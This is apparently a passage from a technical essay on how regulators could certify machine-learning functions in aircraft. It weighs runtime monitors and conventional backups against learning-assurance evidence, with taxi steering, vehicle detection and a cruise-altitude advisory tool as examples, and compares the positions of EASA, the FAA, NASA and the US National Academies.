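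Availability is another reason to keep a learned function, provided it is good enough. Suppose aircraft with a steering network make 1,000 taxi runs a day at one airport, and a backup stops the aircraft when there is a problem. A network that triggers the backup on 1 run in 50 would cause 20 stops a day, which no busy airport would tolerate. A network that triggers it on 1 run in 1,000 would cause one. Both designs may keep aircraft on the pavement equally well, but only the second has a network good enough to be useful.

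Whether the learned function adds anything else depends on why the designers chose it. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention both problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve and problems that machine learning can solve more efficiently. In the first case, no conventional function can do the whole job, so there is no complete backup that would make the network redundant. In the second, a conventional function that can do the whole job exists by definition, so the redundancy argument is strong. In ACAS X, for example, decision diagrams reproduced the collision-avoidance tables exactly and used less memory than networks with a safety net. An applicant who chose machine learning for efficiency should have to show that the efficiency gain is real, and could hardly claim a net safety benefit that the conventional version would also provide.

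### The arguments applied to three designs

The arguments are stronger for some functions than for others. Three designs cover most of the range. The first is a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, with verified brakes as the backup. The second is a network that detects vehicles on a taxiway in darkness or dust, where no other sensor or program can do so reliably. The third is an advisory tool, for which Collins Aerospace provides a real example.

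| Design | Can protection replace evidence? | Can safety rest on conventional parts? | Does the backup make the network unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi steering with a braking backup | To a large extent, where the backup works | Yes, for keeping the aircraft on the pavement | No, because brakes cannot taxi an aircraft |
| Vehicle detection with no other reference | No, because no complete check exists | Only partly, because the guards also have to perceive vehicles | No, because there is no adequate backup |
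| Cruise altitude advice | There is little need for extra protection | Mostly, because the pilot decides and wrong advice does little harm | Possibly, because a conventional algorithm exists |

#### A learned controller with a verified backup

The steering network suits the dependability perspective best, because a verified monitor and brakes can keep the aircraft on the pavement whatever the network does. Explaining the network's errors in detail would add little to that claim, so an applicant could reasonably argue for using SRM to cover gaps in explainability.

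The case for relying on mitigation is weaker when the gaps are in performance evidence. Stopping on a runway is dangerous, and a poor network causes more stops. The designer also needs to know which conditions make the network steer badly so that the system does not hand control back too early.

#### Learned perception with no independent reference

The substitution argument fails for vehicle detection because an applicant has no adequate protection to substitute for learning assurance. A monitor would have to detect the same vehicle in the same dust, and driving more slowly would only make a collision less severe.

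Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this problem and say that both perspectives are necessary. For guards that need learned perception, they propose to reduce the trust placed in each element through diversity, defence in depth, explanations and "micro-ODDs", narrower versions of an operational design domain. All four still depend on evidence about learned components. For instance, an applicant needs to know whether two networks miss the same vehicles before claiming diversity, and needs enough data from each micro-ODD to measure performance there.

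Most of the safety claim in this design therefore has to rest on learning assurance, and the limits of testing restrict how strong that claim can be. If missing a vehicle could have hazardous consequences, there may not yet be a sufficient combination of evidence and protection. The temptation to overstate the benefit of a weak monitor is also greatest in this design. A monitor that catches half of the missed vehicles would be useful, but it would only halve the risk.

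#### An advisory tool

Collins Aerospace developed a function that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins chose the function as a low-risk trial. It has level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendations.

Collins gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results. The two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle new questions on a project. The agreement covers a method of compliance, not approval of a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues include a Collins engineer, so their account comes partly from inside the company.

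The network had to meet its assurance requirements in full, even though a pilot stood between it and the aircraft. The pilot's role instead helped keep the severity low, which determined how much assurance the function needed. Under EASA's table, safety risk mitigation (SRM) appears to be at the applicant's discretion at level D, so there would be little mitigation to substitute for learning assurance.

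The redundancy argument is stronger here than for the other two designs, because the conventional algorithm could in principle do the job without the network. The network's advantage is that it needs less computing. The algorithm is also useful for learning assurance, because engineers could run it on the ground, where computing time matters less, and compare its outputs with the network's for many combinations of weight, wind and temperature.

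This reasoning does not apply to every tool that gives advice. Whether it applies depends on how much a person relies on the advice and how much time they have to question it. The visual landing guidance system only assists the pilot, but a false glide path close to the ground can be hazardous. In the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee makes a related point about medicine. Learned tools for medical imaging and diagnosis are now common, and the practitioner who receives their advice remains responsible for the patient's safety. The committee considers this arrangement generally inconsistent with many approaches to safety-critical systems, where developers should assure compliance without human intervention and demonstrate it before deployment.

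### What the protection needs from learning assurance

Even where the safety claim rests mostly on a conventional backup, that protection still depends on learning assurance. Learning assurance determines how often the backup takes over, defines the ODD that the monitor checks, and supplies the data engineers use to build and test the monitor.

Applicants first estimate the takeover rate from performance tests on the trained model, then from tests on the version that will fly. Operators can later check the estimate in service. Under objective SA-03, EASA asks applicants to define target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that show whether the design assumptions hold. Suppose the safety assessment for the steering network assumes one takeover in 1,000 taxi runs. After 20,000 runs, the fleet should have recorded about 20 takeovers. If it has recorded 60, any hazard that comes with stopping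 is about three times as frequent as the assessment assumed, even if the brakes worked every time. Operators cannot judge whether 60 is normal without a well-supported prediction to compare it with.

An ODD monitor is only as good as the limits developers give it. Suppose they set a bank-angle limit of 10° for a landing network because the aircraft rarely exceeds it on approach, but almost all of the training images show bank angles below 6°. At 8°, the monitor would raise no alert, even though the developers had barely tested the network in those conditions. Objective DM-08 calls for a check that both the ODD and the datasets are appropriate, which should reveal the mismatch. An applicant who skipped that check because "the monitor covers the ODD" would remove the basis for the monitor's limit.

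Errors in the data can damage a monitor in less obvious ways. A daytime landing system might have a monitor that rejects any image as dark as the darkest 1% of the training images. If the darkest 2% of those images are night landings included by mistake, the threshold falls in the middle of them, and the monitor would accept about half of all similar night images. Its code could be correct and traceable to a clear requirement, so only a check of the training data would find the mistake.

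Testing the monitor also depends on learning assurance, because measuring its detection rate requires real network errors with correct labels. Errors from an early, badly trained network may be easier to detect than those from the final one, so testers need the version that will fly and data its developers have not used for training.

These jobs do not require every objective equally. A tight generalisation bound matters a great deal if the applicant claims a low error rate for the network itself, but much less if a verified backup can handle frequent errors safely. Explaining each misplaced runway corner may help developers improve the model, but comparing the output with satellite position works without an explanation. Mitigation can therefore justify less work in some areas, but it requires more in others because an applicant who relies on a monitor needs better data on the rare conditions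 in which the network and monitor might fail together.

### Positions in the United States

NASA does not approve aircraft, but its research covers both ends of the spectrum. Its 2024 flight tests of safety functions around an unassured autopilot were close to the dependability end. Fenn and colleagues, some of them at NASA, set stricter conditions for a level A function, which still include level C assurance of the learned part. On that view, a wrapper can reduce the learning assurance required but cannot eliminate it.

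The National Academies committee mainly wants to shift from investigating safety after accidents to having manufacturers demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use. It also recommends wider use of review boards like those for human-subjects research, so that developers plan their safety measures and submit to oversight before deployment. The committee thinks governments have made meaningful progress on AI guidance, but that this guidance alone cannot adequately address the stringent requirements of safety-critical systems.

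Aviation already works largely in this way, and the committee notes that the FAA generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system. The recommendation also concerns the safety of the whole system, so it does not settle how much evidence the network needs. An applicant with a mediocre network and an excellent backup could in principle satisfy it. However, the committee would not be satisfied if an applicant put a function into wide use and relied on service experience to find out whether the monitor works.

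The FAA's position is more specific. Bezzecchi and colleagues contrast its approach with EASA's. EASA writes general guidance first and then applies it to projects, while the FAA learns from individual projects and expects broader standards to follow. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA set out seven principles:

- work within the existing aviation safety system, and use new methods only where existing ones are clearly insufficient;
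- adopt AI only if it meets strong safety criteria, and preferably if it improves safety or efficiency;
- avoid treating AI as a person, so that designers and developers remain accountable;
- distinguish models that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in operation, and begin with the fixed ones;
- start with narrow, less critical functions and expand as confidence grows;
- gain early experience in lower-risk settings such as drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights;
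- rely on standards that industry develops by consensus.

The FAA therefore limits early risk mainly through its choice of applications. Like EASA's initial limit on criticality, this approach has an advantage over a monitor because it works even when nobody knows how the network will fail.

The two agencies differ more over what counts as evidence. The FAA is concerned that the draft joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the model that will fly. It wants applicants to set requirements for the model's properties and provide specific evidence that the deployed system meets them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, these properties include how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones, how it behaves inside and outside its ODD, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity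 to small input changes, and whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

The FAA's list offers a useful alternative to choosing between EASA's full process and a good safety net. How closely an applicant follows a learning process does not determine whether the resulting model is good. The list concentrates on the evidence most important for a wrapper, such as the expected error and the behaviour outside the ODD. It is less suited to finding problems that the test data share with the training data, and process controls protect better against those.

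The joint standard may bring the agencies closer, but not for the most critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its first release will cover only levels C and D, because the working group has not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B. They advise companies to prepare for the strictest requirements of either agency until both accept a common method. A company that wants to sell a learned function in both Europe and the United States would gain little from persuading EASA to accept a monitor in place of performance evidence, because the FAA would still ask how the model itself performs.
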